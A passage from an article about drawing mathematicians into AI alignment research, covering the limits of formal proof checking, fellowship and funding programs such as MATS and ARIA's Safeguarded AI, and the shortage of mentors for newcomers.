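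A proof checker can't make that judgment. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that produces a correct, formally checked proof of a weaker statement than its user intended. The same could happen with a theorem about safety. A checker could confirm that the theorem followed from its assumptions without anyone having to read 616,000 lines of code, but someone who knew both AI and mathematics would still have to read the assumptions and decide whether they described the AI in question.

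This affects which theorists are worth recruiting. Someone famous for answering other people's questions may have less to offer than someone who has introduced useful definitions. Sarnak says Tsimerman is both a problem solver and a theory builder, so Tsimerman may be less exposed than his own account suggests.

If Tsimerman's forecast is right and extends to every part of mathematical work, the advantage will not last long. Abbott needed about a year to learn neuroscience. A theorist who took as long to learn alignment, starting in the summer of 2026, would have about a year left before AI overtook them. People would still have to decide whether to trust the alignment research that AI systems produced. Theorists might be good at that, but most of them would have signed up for a different job.

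### Places, money and mentors

Newcomers can now choose from many programs:

- **The Alignment Project** funded about one in 13 applications in its first round. The fund had grown to about £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.
- **ARIA**, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set aside £59 million in 2024 for a program called Safeguarded AI. Among other things, it pays mathematicians to develop languages for describing the world so precisely that a computer could check a proof that an AI's plan is safe.
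- **Iliad** held a conference on the mathematics of alignment for about a hundred people in 2024, and now also runs a month-long course.
- **MATS** pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organizations of their own.
- **Principles of Intelligence** runs a fellowship of similar length, which gives people from fields such as mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy a mentor in AI safety.

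These programs are much shorter than the Sloan fellowships in neuroscience. Iliad's course is more like the summer course on phage, but alignment has no single experimental system for such a course to teach.

Most of the programs also suit beginners better than established researchers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is unreasonable to ask people with good careers to quit, take a large pay cut and spend three months on a fellowship with no job at the end. The alternative would be to seek out people with outstanding records, invite them to a short workshop and then pay for their move. Organizers have already tried the first part with champion debaters, and the post suggests trying it with mathematicians and physicists.

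The post is probably right about the obstacles but too optimistic about how quickly people can learn the field. It estimates that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach experienced people enough about AI safety. That may be enough for someone who will manage an office, but Abbott, a researcher, needed far more. One skeptical reader replied that most people need help to learn another way of seeing the world, and that some of the obstacles are useful because they filter out people who aren't committed.

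Neither Tsimerman nor Aaronson needed a fellowship. Very famous researchers can arrange their own moves, so the lack of a suitable program matters most for good professors who are not famous enough for a company to contact them.

The field is shorter of people who can teach than of money. Xiaoyu He estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars a year are already available for safety research, and expects mathematicians to find it easier to get grants from philanthropists than from the US government. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what was known by late April, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It still projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one in 2026, while estimates of the whole workforce on existential risk from AI start at about 1,100.

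Junior researchers need supervision, and few experienced people are available to provide it. Organizations therefore prefer to hire people who can already work on their own, and turn away many who would become useful with a year of help. The review concludes that new programs would do the most good if they aimed at people who are more senior.

Eminent newcomers could eventually relieve this shortage, since a professor who has supervised twenty doctoral students knows how to run a research group. But at first they will make it worse, because they too are beginners in alignment, and the people best able to teach them are the ones junior researchers are already waiting for.

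Irving and Murfet's organization, Resolution, has run into this problem despite its large grant. It works on the kind of theory that attracts mathematicians, but in 2026 a mathematician leaving a postdoctoral job for AI safety reported that its learning theory team had stopped taking applications. The team had received more applications than it could handle, and the organization's hiring managers were spending their time building up other teams.
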